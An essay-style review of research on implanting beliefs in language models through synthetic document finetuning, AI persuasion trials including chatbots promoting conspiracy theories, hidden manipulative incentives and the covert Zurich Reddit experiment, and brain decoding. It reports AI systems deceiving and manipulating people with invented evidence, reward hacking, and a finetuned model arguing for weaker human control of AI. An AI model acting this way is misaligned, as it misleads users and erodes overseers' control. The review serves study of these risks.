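How plausible a claim is to a model also depends on the model's earlier training data. The probability that the model assigned to a claim before SDF explained about 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most measures. An owner who controlled pre-training could filter the true account out of the data before using SDF. A claim that would otherwise be egregious might then be as easy to implant as one about an event after the training data end. None of these studies tested filtering and SDF together.

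An official history also tells people who the heroes were and what to think of them, whereas Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts. They acknowledge that connected systems of belief, or beliefs about values, may be different. The evidence on values is mixed. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The models' opinions changed when the researchers asked about these subjects directly, but their behaviour in other tasks did not. Training models on liberal or conservative conversations did change their behaviour in other tasks.

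Documents about the model itself may have more influence. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a written description of how the models should behave, before their usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the description their documents discussed. The researchers used this to make models behave less harmfully when acting as agents, but a state could use the same method with its own description.

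In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that merely discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack could either increase or decrease the behavior. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. They present these results as preliminary.

But a belief about a behaviour does not always control the behaviour's effects. Training a model to reward-hack can make it misbehave more generally, which is known as emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to prevent this by first implanting a belief about reward hacking with SDF, but it did not work.

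SDF also leaves traces that a suspicious user could look for. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted claim, because the synthetic documents tended to describe the claim as surprising. A careful propagandist could remove such language. Someone with both the original and the altered model could use a better method. Slocum and colleagues found that the average difference between the two models' activations revealed the subject of the implanted claim, even when the models were processing unrelated text. They showed this for a version of SDF that left out the ordinary web pages and the marker, both of which make the traces fainter.

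Implanting a belief can also leave a trace by making the model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including an invented mineral called orrenite and an invented river. On average, the original model gave the invented things less than a 1% chance of being real. After ordinary SDF on a single false claim, the average was 34%, although the models remained just as confident about real things. An owner who installed an official history this way might also make the chatbot more credulous about everything else.

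### Whether reading or editing can wrong a model

An official history implanted in a model would harm the people who relied on it. The model might be a victim too if it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. Most people think a dog has moral status and a thermostat does not, but nobody knows whether a language model does.

In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) observe that many safety measures, such as deception, surveillance and alteration, would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans or other animals. They conclude that the tension is real and moderately strong, and recommend looking for measures that serve both safety and welfare before deciding how to trade one against the other.

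SDF involves both deceiving a model and altering it. The human equivalent would be to replace someone's memory of an election without their knowledge and leave them to defend the false version to strangers. Probes and other tools for reading a model's activations are closer to surveillance. Anyone who thinks that people have a right to private thoughts and that a model might have moral status needs to explain why reading its activations is acceptable.

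One possible justification for reading a model's thoughts is that developers have no better way to find out whether a powerful system is dangerous. It would work like a warrant to search a house, permitting the search without showing that the model has no claim to privacy. It gives little support to a company that reads activations only to learn more about its customers.

The harm from an implanted belief would depend on what the belief is. A false belief about cakes would probably not matter to a model even if it had interests, but a belief that an executive was about to shut it down might matter a great deal if the model could feel anything like fear. Developers can at least keep an unaltered copy of the model, which nobody can do with a person, though that may not help the altered copy.

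Developers also have a reason to be honest with models that does not depend on the models' moral status. They may someday need a capable model to believe them, for example when they tell it that an emergency is real or promise it something in return for revealing hidden goals. A model that knew developers routinely planted false beliefs in models would have good reason to doubt what they said.

Knowing about synthetic document finetuning (SDF) does not seem to make current models more resistant to it. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining SDF, then used SDF to implant false beliefs in that model. The beliefs took hold as well as they did without the earlier training. Deceiving models therefore has few practical drawbacks for now, but developers could lose credibility with later models that learn what happened to earlier ones.

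Developers could compromise by reserving one kind of message for statements they guarantee to be true, while using invented scenarios elsewhere. The model would have trouble checking this, because training could also give it a false belief about whether its developers had kept the guarantee.

Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that it cares about being honest with Claude, but must weigh this against other needs, such as testing the model in artificial situations. According to *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026), Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. It has still banned users from sustained and needless cruelty towards them. The ban does not cover research, including experiments that implant beliefs.

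Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, holds that AI systems are not conscious and cannot suffer. If he is right, nobody can wrong a model by editing it. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that he also considers it dangerous to protect models' welfare, because he thinks a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control. This is an objection to teaching models certain things about themselves, and a developer could accept it without lying to them.

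Belief implanting makes the disagreement harder to settle. An obvious way to find out whether something hurts a person is to ask them, but a model's answer could have been implanted. A developer who shared Suleyman's worry could train a model on thousands of documents stating that it has no feelings, and a developer with the opposite view could train one on documents stating that it does. Each model might then keep giving the answer it was trained to give when questioned, whether or not that answer was true.

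## Experiments on changing people's beliefs through conversation with AI

A chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, and its operator can decide what it argues for. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in trials that measure how much talking with a chatbot changes their beliefs.

### What a ten-point shift means

Most of the trials share a design. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer assigns them at random either to a chatbot that argues for one side or to a control group, and afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The control group often talks to a chatbot about something else. For example, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, might ask a control participant to rate the claim that social media make people stupid, but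 to discuss whether dogs are better than cats. The effect of the persuasion is then

effect = (average change in the persuaded group) − (average change in the control group)

If the average rating rises from 45 to 56 in the persuaded group and from 45 to 47 in the control group, the effect is 9 points. Subtracting the control group's change removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as people giving a milder answer the second time they see a question.

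Suppose ten people hold opinions spread evenly along the scale, at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, so that five oppose the proposal and five favour it. If a conversation raises every rating by ten points, only the person at 45 changes sides, and the group now favours the proposal by six to four. In a large population with the same even spread, a two-point shift would move about 2% of people across the middle, which could decide a close referendum. Real opinions are seldom spread so evenly, so the number who change sides depends on how many people started near the middle.

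An average can also hide large differences between people. When Moore and colleagues asked for a new rating after every message, 44 of 84 people barely changed their ratings. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then gradually moved partway back.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to win them over on one of 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Across the conditions they tested, the average effect was 9.4 points. They also varied the models and methods to find out what made the difference:

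| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion-predicting model (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method (companies' own models) | 0.6 |
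| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3, not statistically significant |

Model size mattered less than post-training. Among models that companies had post-trained using their own methods, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. An actor with a good training method could therefore produce a more persuasive model than a rival with a larger one.

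Personalisation did little to increase persuasion, despite fears of individually targeted propaganda after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The researchers tried giving the model each person's initial opinion and reasons, and they also trained models on participants' age, gender, party and other details. No version increased persuasion by more than one point. Tailoring may still matter, because even a chatbot that starts out knowing nothing about someone can respond to the objections they raise.

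The persuasion training that worked best had three steps:

1. Collect 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people whose opinions were on record before and after.
2. Train another copy of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the person's belief will change. This is the reward model. It resembles the second model in RLHF, but it predicts changes of mind instead of preferences.
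3. At every turn, have the persuading model write at least 12 possible replies, and send the one that the reward model scores highest.

The reward model scores each possible reply based on the conversation so far, and the participant sees the reply with the highest score. The persuading model's weights don't change.

This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That is true of the Llama model, which could run on a laptop, but a version of GPT-4o selected its replies. The researchers trained that version through OpenAI's service and needed tens of thousands of conversations with measured results to do it, so a propagandist would have to replace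 both the model and the data.

In a smaller trial, a different kind of training helped. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave 835 Americans written arguments from an 8-billion-weight Llama model at different stages of training. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, while further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing. The starting model partly explains the difference from the larger study. It had been trained on conspiracy websites, because earlier versions refused to write persuasively, and may have had more room to improve. GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text in this trial, which suggests that the conversation itself matters.

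### Facts, true and false

The models were most persuasive when instructed to provide information. Instructions based on psychological theory, such as appealing to the person's moral values or listening sympathetically before arguing, worked less well than just asking the models to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

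Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. The reward model also lowered accuracy slightly. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

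When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors therefore seem more like a by-product of making so many claims than a cause of persuasion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the importance of sheer quantity by comparing AI with skilled people. They recruited competitive debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The other human persuaders included canvassers from a fundraising firm. The table gives each group's effect compared with a chat about a non-political topic:

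| Persuader | Effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

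The AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

Participants' sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. This makes the usual distinction between persuasion and manipulation less clear. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes is given reasons, as in persuasion, but has no time to evaluate them.

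The finding about quantity is also the kind that worried Miller's commenter, since it helps every cause equally. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, does not release most of the conversations. It cites privacy and the risk that somebody would train a persuasive model on transcripts labelled with their results.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories and into them

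*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports a well-known success for AI persuasion. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. It had not risen significantly two months later. Belief fell somewhat even among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview.

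Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* later reported that the researchers had inconsistently applied their criteria for including participants, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the paper's public dataset. The basic finding still looks secure. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset, released in September 2026, has 2,044 people in the main analyses and still shows a reduction of about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments. In a further experiment with 1,297 people, *Just the facts* found that the effect persisted under most changes to the conversation.

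The same method also works in reverse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for the theory or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the researchers had assigned:

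| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two rows, the differences between the columns are small enough to be due to chance. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference because the ordinary version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. The effects of arguing against the theories are close to those in the 2024 study, but the comparison is rough because the earlier participants already believed their theories, so their belief had more room to decrease.

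One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the idea with invented evidence, the participant was 99% confident. This fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which the model corrected its own false claims. On average, participants also believed the theory less after the correction than they had at the start. This is encouraging, but a real propagandist would not correct the false claims a few minutes later.

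Arguing for the truth had some advantages, including more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when GPT-4o argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

The instruction to use only accurate information also gave arguing against a theory a large advantage over promoting it. When told to promote a theory under this instruction, the model did not do so in about 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing facts. When it did comply, it was less convincing than without the instruction. This gives some support to the suggestion in *Control Symmetry* that factual accuracy might favour good uses over bad ones. However, the model could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which checking each claim separately might not detect.

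GPT-5.2 showed the same bias towards the truth without the instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three recent models mostly complied. A developer can therefore build a chatbot that resists this use, but the protection depends on the developer wanting it. Someone who runs their own copy of a model with public weights can leave out the instruction or train away the resistance.

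### Hidden motives and unrequested persuasion

In these trials the chatbot openly took a side. A company that wanted to influence its customers would more likely hide its aim inside ordinary advice. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of influence with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps help, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some unknowingly talked to a version with a hidden incentive. A harmful incentive might be to sell paid products or make a lonely user dependent on the chatbot, while a prosocial one would be to steer the user towards something good for them. The researchers also varied whether the model had a profile of the user.

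Participants rated a statement related to the hidden aim before and after the conversation, for example that paid mental health tools generally work better than free practices. Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations. The methods' scores did not correlate with how much participants' beliefs had changed. A company that screened its chatbot for manipulative language could therefore miss the conversations that influenced people most.

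Language models were moderately good at predicting the change directly, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, though some consistently predicted too much change and others too little. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people. Better predictions would help a company find harmful conversations, but they would also help a manipulator, because the reward model in the 2025 study was itself a model that predicts belief change. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which an AI given only a hidden aim moved people towards harmful choices almost as effectively as one given explicit psychological tactics.

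A chatbot may change people's opinions even if nobody assigns it a position or tells it to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who only recorded their own views. The researchers assigned the model one of the two positions or none, and never told it to persuade. Both assigned positions moved opinions, but the pro-feminist one moved them more. With no assigned position, the model still moved people in the pro-feminist direction. It flattered almost everyone, but flattery was not associated with changes of opinion.

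Training had probably given the model a leaning, which it expressed without instructions. If so, whoever controls post-training could influence users without telling the model to persuade them. That conclusion rests on only one model and one subject, and another model might lean the other way or hardly at all.

Training a model to argue for harmless claims can also make it more likely to argue for harmful ones. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on about 1,000 arguments for uncontroversial claims, excluding any written to deceive. They then had it talk with simulated users who disagreed with various statements, without asking it to persuade them. After training, the model tried to persuade users of 59% of the conspiracy theories, up from 23% before, and of 33% of the statements that would weaken human control of AI, up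 from 25%.

Attempts rose from 0% to 4% for claims that almost everyone would find abhorrent. In one case, a user said that kidnapping and torturing people was wrong, and the model replied that extreme measures might sometimes be necessary to prevent greater harm. The original model had agreed with the user.

Steering the model's activations towards traits such as evil or sycophancy did not reliably have this effect, and neither did steering with a vector made from examples of persuasion. But training the model on the replies of an "evil" character raised attempts on the abhorrent claims to 82%. Chang and colleagues measured how often the model tried to persuade simulated users, so the results do not show that it would have convinced anyone. They suggest that a company training a sales assistant could unintentionally make it more argumentative on every subject. Such accidents matter legally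 because the European Union's ban on manipulative AI extends to unintended effects.

### The Reddit experiment

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025, its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had experimented on its members. Over several months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards.

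Some of the accounts posed as people whose experience would have lent weight to their arguments, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a second language model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. According to New Scientist, the researchers also falsely told their models that the users had given informed consent.

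In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments did. Members of r/changemyview publicly award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their view, so the researchers could count successes without a survey. The figure is suggestive because nobody paid these people to read the comments. But members have volunteered to hear opposing arguments, and a delta may mean only that a comment made a good point. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to human or AI replies, so the two sets of conversations may have differed in other ways.

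The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and said they had checked each comment before posting it. After the protests, they decided not to publish, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

Testing whether AI could covertly influence a real community required covertly influencing its members. The trials on conspiracy theories show that researchers can study deception with more care. Participants agreed to take part, and researchers told those the chatbot had misled and corrected the false information before they left. The drawback is that people who know they are in a study may behave differently.

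### From a survey to the outside world

The trials are limited in what they can show about propaganda for three reasons: they measure what people say, they measure it shortly after the conversation, and the participants were paid to have that conversation.

Opinions changed by talking with an AI usually drift back toward where they started. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on conspiracy believers was an exception and lasted, possibly because people who stop believing in a plot seldom meet new evidence for it, while they often hear new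 arguments about taxes or immigration.

A change in stated belief may not lead to action either. In the 2026 trials, after chatbots argued people out of a conspiracy theory, the share who said they would publicly support it on social media fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who said they would publicly oppose it rose by 22. Arguing people into a theory had much less effect on what they said they would post, even though private belief moved about as far. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe. However, these were mock posts that nobody published.

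The best evidence on whether these conversations change what people do comes from charitable giving. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity, increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a control conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. Giving up a few pence of an unexpected bonus is only a small cost, and a vote or a large donation may be much harder to change.

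Holding people's attention may be the greatest obstacle to changing their beliefs this way. The political conversations in the comparison with experts typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people would argue with a stranger's chatbot without being paid. Even paid participants drop out. Of the 2,644 Italians who registered for *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) to discuss climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with a chatbot once a week, only 814 completed all four conversations.

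Evidence from actual influence campaigns is consistent with this. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) describes two campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026. The Iranian operators posed as seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which appeared to attract little attention. The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

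The Russian campaign's success seems to have come more from forgery and an apparently respectable institution than from persuasive conversation. These cases show that writing a persuasive comment is much easier than getting people to read it. AI persuasion may still work in the field, since OpenAI could report only the campaigns it found, and attention is a poor measure of changed beliefs.

A company with a popular chatbot does not need to get people to start a conversation. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to such chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had access to the same persuasive AI, its suppliers could still influence the outcome by deciding which positions it would argue for. If a chatbot moved 100 million people by the two points that remained at their follow-up, and opinions were spread evenly along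 the scale, about two million people would change sides. This estimate assumes that ordinary users would respond like paid volunteers and sit through the same sort of argument. Users might stop listening, or the effects of repeated conversations might add up, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research.

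## Experiments on reading and altering the brain

A persuasive chatbot can respond only to what people choose to tell it, whereas a brain recording might reveal thoughts they keep to themselves. Brain stimulation might change those thoughts without any argument. Researchers have made much more progress on reading thoughts than on changing them.

### How a semantic decoder works

A semantic decoder turns brain activity into text that means roughly the same as what a person heard or imagined. Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin built an influential one. *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans* (Freeman, 2023) presents it as a possible aid for people who cannot speak. The decoder uses fMRI, whose signal changes so slowly that each brain image mixes responses to many words.

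Working backwards from a mixed image to the words is very hard. Predicting the image from the words is easier, so the decoder guesses and checks:

1. Record a person's brain activity while they listen to many hours of stories.
2. Fit a model that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the meaning of the words the person has just heard.
3. For a new recording, have a language model propose several ways the text might continue.
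4. Predict the activity that each proposal would cause, keep the proposals that fit the recording best, and repeat.

The language model represents the meaning of the words at scan *t* as a list of numbers, *s*(*t*). The predicted activity is then

*r*(*t*) = *W*₁*s*(*t* − 1) + *W*₂*s*(*t* − 2) + …

where the *W*s are weights fitted to the training recordings. Each term allows for words the person heard one scan earlier, two scans earlier and so on.

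Suppose the decoder has reached "I got into the", and the new recording shows activity of (2, 5) at two points in the brain. The language model proposes three words:

| Proposed word | Predicted activity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| car | (2, 4) | 1 |
| truck | (3, 4) | 2 |
| bath | (6, 1) | 32 |

The decoder keeps "car" and "truck" and drops "bath". "Car" and "truck" are similar in meaning, so they predict similar brain activity, and a little noise could make the decoder rank "truck" first. Decoders of this kind therefore often recover the gist but get the exact words wrong.

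For example, one participant heard a speaker say "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription, is the number of words someone would have to change, add or remove to match the original, divided by the number of words in the original. Here it is 9 / 7, or 129%, although the meaning is close. In his notes on the research, Andy Matuschak calls the decoder's overall error rates of 92% to 94% misleading for this reason.

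Some errors do change the meaning. In another story, the narrator did not know whether to scream, cry or run away, and told someone to leave her alone. The decoded text kept the screaming and crying but attributed the demand to a different woman. A patient using the decoder to talk to her family could correct this mistake, but a police officer trying to establish who threatened whom would have no way to notice it.

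### Whether the person has to cooperate

Tang and colleagues trained each decoder on 16 hours of scans from one person, then tested whether it would work on an unwilling subject. A decoder trained on other people's brains did little better than chance. Participants could also resist a decoder trained on their own brain. According to Doctrow, in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, the decoder failed to reproduce a story when listeners concentrated on naming and imagining animals, or told themselves a different story.

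The resistance test is reassuring only about decoding what someone hears. An interrogator would be more interested in a memory or an opinion, and a memory may be harder to keep out of mind when somebody has just asked about it. The interrogator may also be able to detect resistance. If he plays a story and the decoder produces a list of animals, he can tell that the prisoner is not listening and threaten him until he does.

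Later research has weakened the protection that came from the need for so much training data. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes how researchers transferred semantic decoders from one person to another using silent films. A reference participant spends hours listening to stories, which provide the data for an ordinary decoder. The reference participant and a new person then watch the same films, and the researchers fit a converter, *M*, that translates the new person's activity into the reference participant's:

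*r*(reference) ≈ *M* × *r*(new person)

Researchers can then convert any other recording from the new person and run the existing decoder on it. Tang and Alexander Huth reported in 2025 that about an hour of recordings from the new person was enough.

The films contain no words, so the new person does not have to follow a story. *Rapid cortical mapping* proposes a related method for studying language in children and in people who have trouble understanding speech. Wordless films would also help an interrogator whose prisoner refused to listen.

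Transfer between people also works for pictures. In *Through their eyes*, researchers aligned several people's brain activity with that of one participant, using 952 images they had all seen. They could then use that participant's decoder to reconstruct what the others were looking at. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* notes, however, that decoders trained on pictures and tested on language, or the reverse, always do worse than decoders tested on the kind of material they were trained on.

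A subject no longer has to provide 16 hours of training data, but must still lie motionless in a scanner and watch the screen. Anyone can spoil an fMRI recording by moving their head, but a wearable device would be harder to defeat that way. Airhart reports in *From Thought to Text* that the researchers expect their approach to carry over to functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen at a lower resolution by shining light through the skull.

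### Decoding inner speech

Implanted electrodes record far more detail. Most speech implants decode attempted speech, in which a paralysed person tries to move the muscles used for talking. *AI Decodes Inner Thoughts* (2026) lists a system from 2024 that did this with 97.5% accuracy at 32 words a minute. Attempting to speak is tiring, so in a study published in August 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people could just imagine the words.

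The four participants had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Imagined speech produced patterns there that were very similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got 26% to 54% of the words in imagined sentences wrong, depending on the participant.

The researchers also looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. When participants silently counted the pink circles on a screen, the decoder picked up the numbers. It also picked up traces of the words people used to memorise a sequence of arrows. But *AI Decodes Inner Thoughts* reports that the output was largely gibberish when the researchers gave open-ended instructions, such as to think of a favourite quotation.

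This decoder is therefore more likely to reveal a telephone number that a person is silently rehearsing than one the person merely knows. It is even less likely to reveal beliefs, since few people silently recite their political opinions word by word.

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards against accidental disclosure. First, they trained a decoder of attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. Second, they added a password for people who wanted to use inner speech. The decoder did nothing until the user imagined saying "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

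Both safeguards protect a patient when the device works as its makers intended. The password is part of the software, so whoever runs the software can remove it. It would not protect a prisoner whose guards ran the software.

### Describing what a person sees or remembers

A decoder can work without relying on a person thinking in words. In 2025, Tomoyasu Horikawa, a researcher at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, described a method he calls mind captioning. Six people watched more than 2,000 short video clips in an fMRI scanner. Other people had written captions for the clips. Horikawa used a language model to convert each caption into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then fitted a second model to predict those numbers from the viewers' brain activity.

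To describe a new clip, the software predicts the numbers from the recording and then searches for a sentence that matches them. It starts with a meaningless string and repeatedly replaces words with suggestions from a second language model, keeping the changes that bring the sentence's meaning closer to the prediction. The descriptions were good enough to pick out the right clip from 100 about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

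Participants then recalled clips from memory in the scanner. Accuracy fell but was still close to 40% for the best participants. The method also worked when Horikawa left out the brain areas that specialise in language, so it does not seem to rely on people describing the clips to themselves.

A description of what someone is remembering is closer to what an investigator would want than a transcript of inner speech. A detective might hope to find out which of several rooms a suspect was remembering. But Horikawa's participants had spent many hours in the scanner, and they recalled particular clips because he asked them to. A suspect could picture his own kitchen instead, and a description of it would not tell the detective whether he had ever been in the other rooms.

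### What stimulation can change

Altering the brain with the same precision is much further off. Takashi Kozai, who studies brain implants, describes in *Aren't you worried about mind control?* (2026) what people feel when researchers stimulate the part of the brain that handles touch in the hand. One electrode may produce buzzing, the next tapping, and another further away a cooling sensation. In the visual area, each electrode produces a spot of light or darkness, and the spots do not combine into a picture. The researchers can find out what a pulse felt like only by asking the person.

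Kozai compares brain stimulation to putting a charge on the wiring of an office building, which makes lights flicker and speakers crackle on every floor but doesn't send anyone a message. To implant in a person the belief that an election was fair, someone would need to know which pattern of activity corresponds to that belief in that person's brain and reproduce it in many neurons at once.

Brain stimulation can influence a choice without carrying any message. Daria Knoch and colleagues showed this in 2006 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject very unequal offers. The researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area at the front of the brain on the right side, the left side or, as a control, neither side. Participants whose right side was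 disrupted accepted unfair offers far more often than the others did, although they still said the offers were very unfair.

In 2016 Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported an effect on beliefs. They used brain stimulation to reduce activity in an area involved in responding to threats, then reminded participants of death, which can make people profess more religious belief. These participants reported about a third less religious belief than a group who received sham stimulation, and were more positive about an immigrant who had criticised the United States.

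Holbrook's group repeated the experiment in 2020 with a better control, in which some people received real stimulation over an unrelated part of the brain. The group again found an effect on religious belief, but only in people it had reminded of death. It did not find the effect on attitudes to outsiders again, perhaps because this time it asked about loyalty to a university instead of a country. The stimulation seems to have weakened people's reaction to the thought of death rather than removed their faith.

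The effects of a single session of this kind usually wear off within about an hour, and they push everyone in whatever direction the disrupted area allows. A government might find it useful to make soldiers put up with unfair treatment, but it could not use these methods to choose what the soldiers believed. An hour of conversation with a chatbot would be cheaper and could address any subject.

### Conduit's 10,000 hours

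Brain reading without surgery or fMRI has advanced quickly for people who are trying to communicate. *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required* describes Meta's first Brain2Qwerty system, which recorded the magnetic fields of volunteers' brains while they typed, then used AI to guess what they had typed. The recording method, magnetoencephalography (MEG), responds much faster than fMRI but needs a bulky machine in a shielded room. The AI got 32% of the characters wrong with MEG and did much worse with EEG. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) introduced a second version, which decodes sentences as people type them and, according to the company, approaches the accuracy of methods that require surgery. Meta released the training code for both versions.

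Typing is easy to decode because the brain has to prepare each finger movement. Transcribing speech from recordings made outside the skull has been harder. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones wrote in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) that earlier attempts had not beaten chance on standard measures. Their system scored 1.4 to 2.6 times as high as previous work on BLEU, which measures how much a text overlaps with the correct wording.

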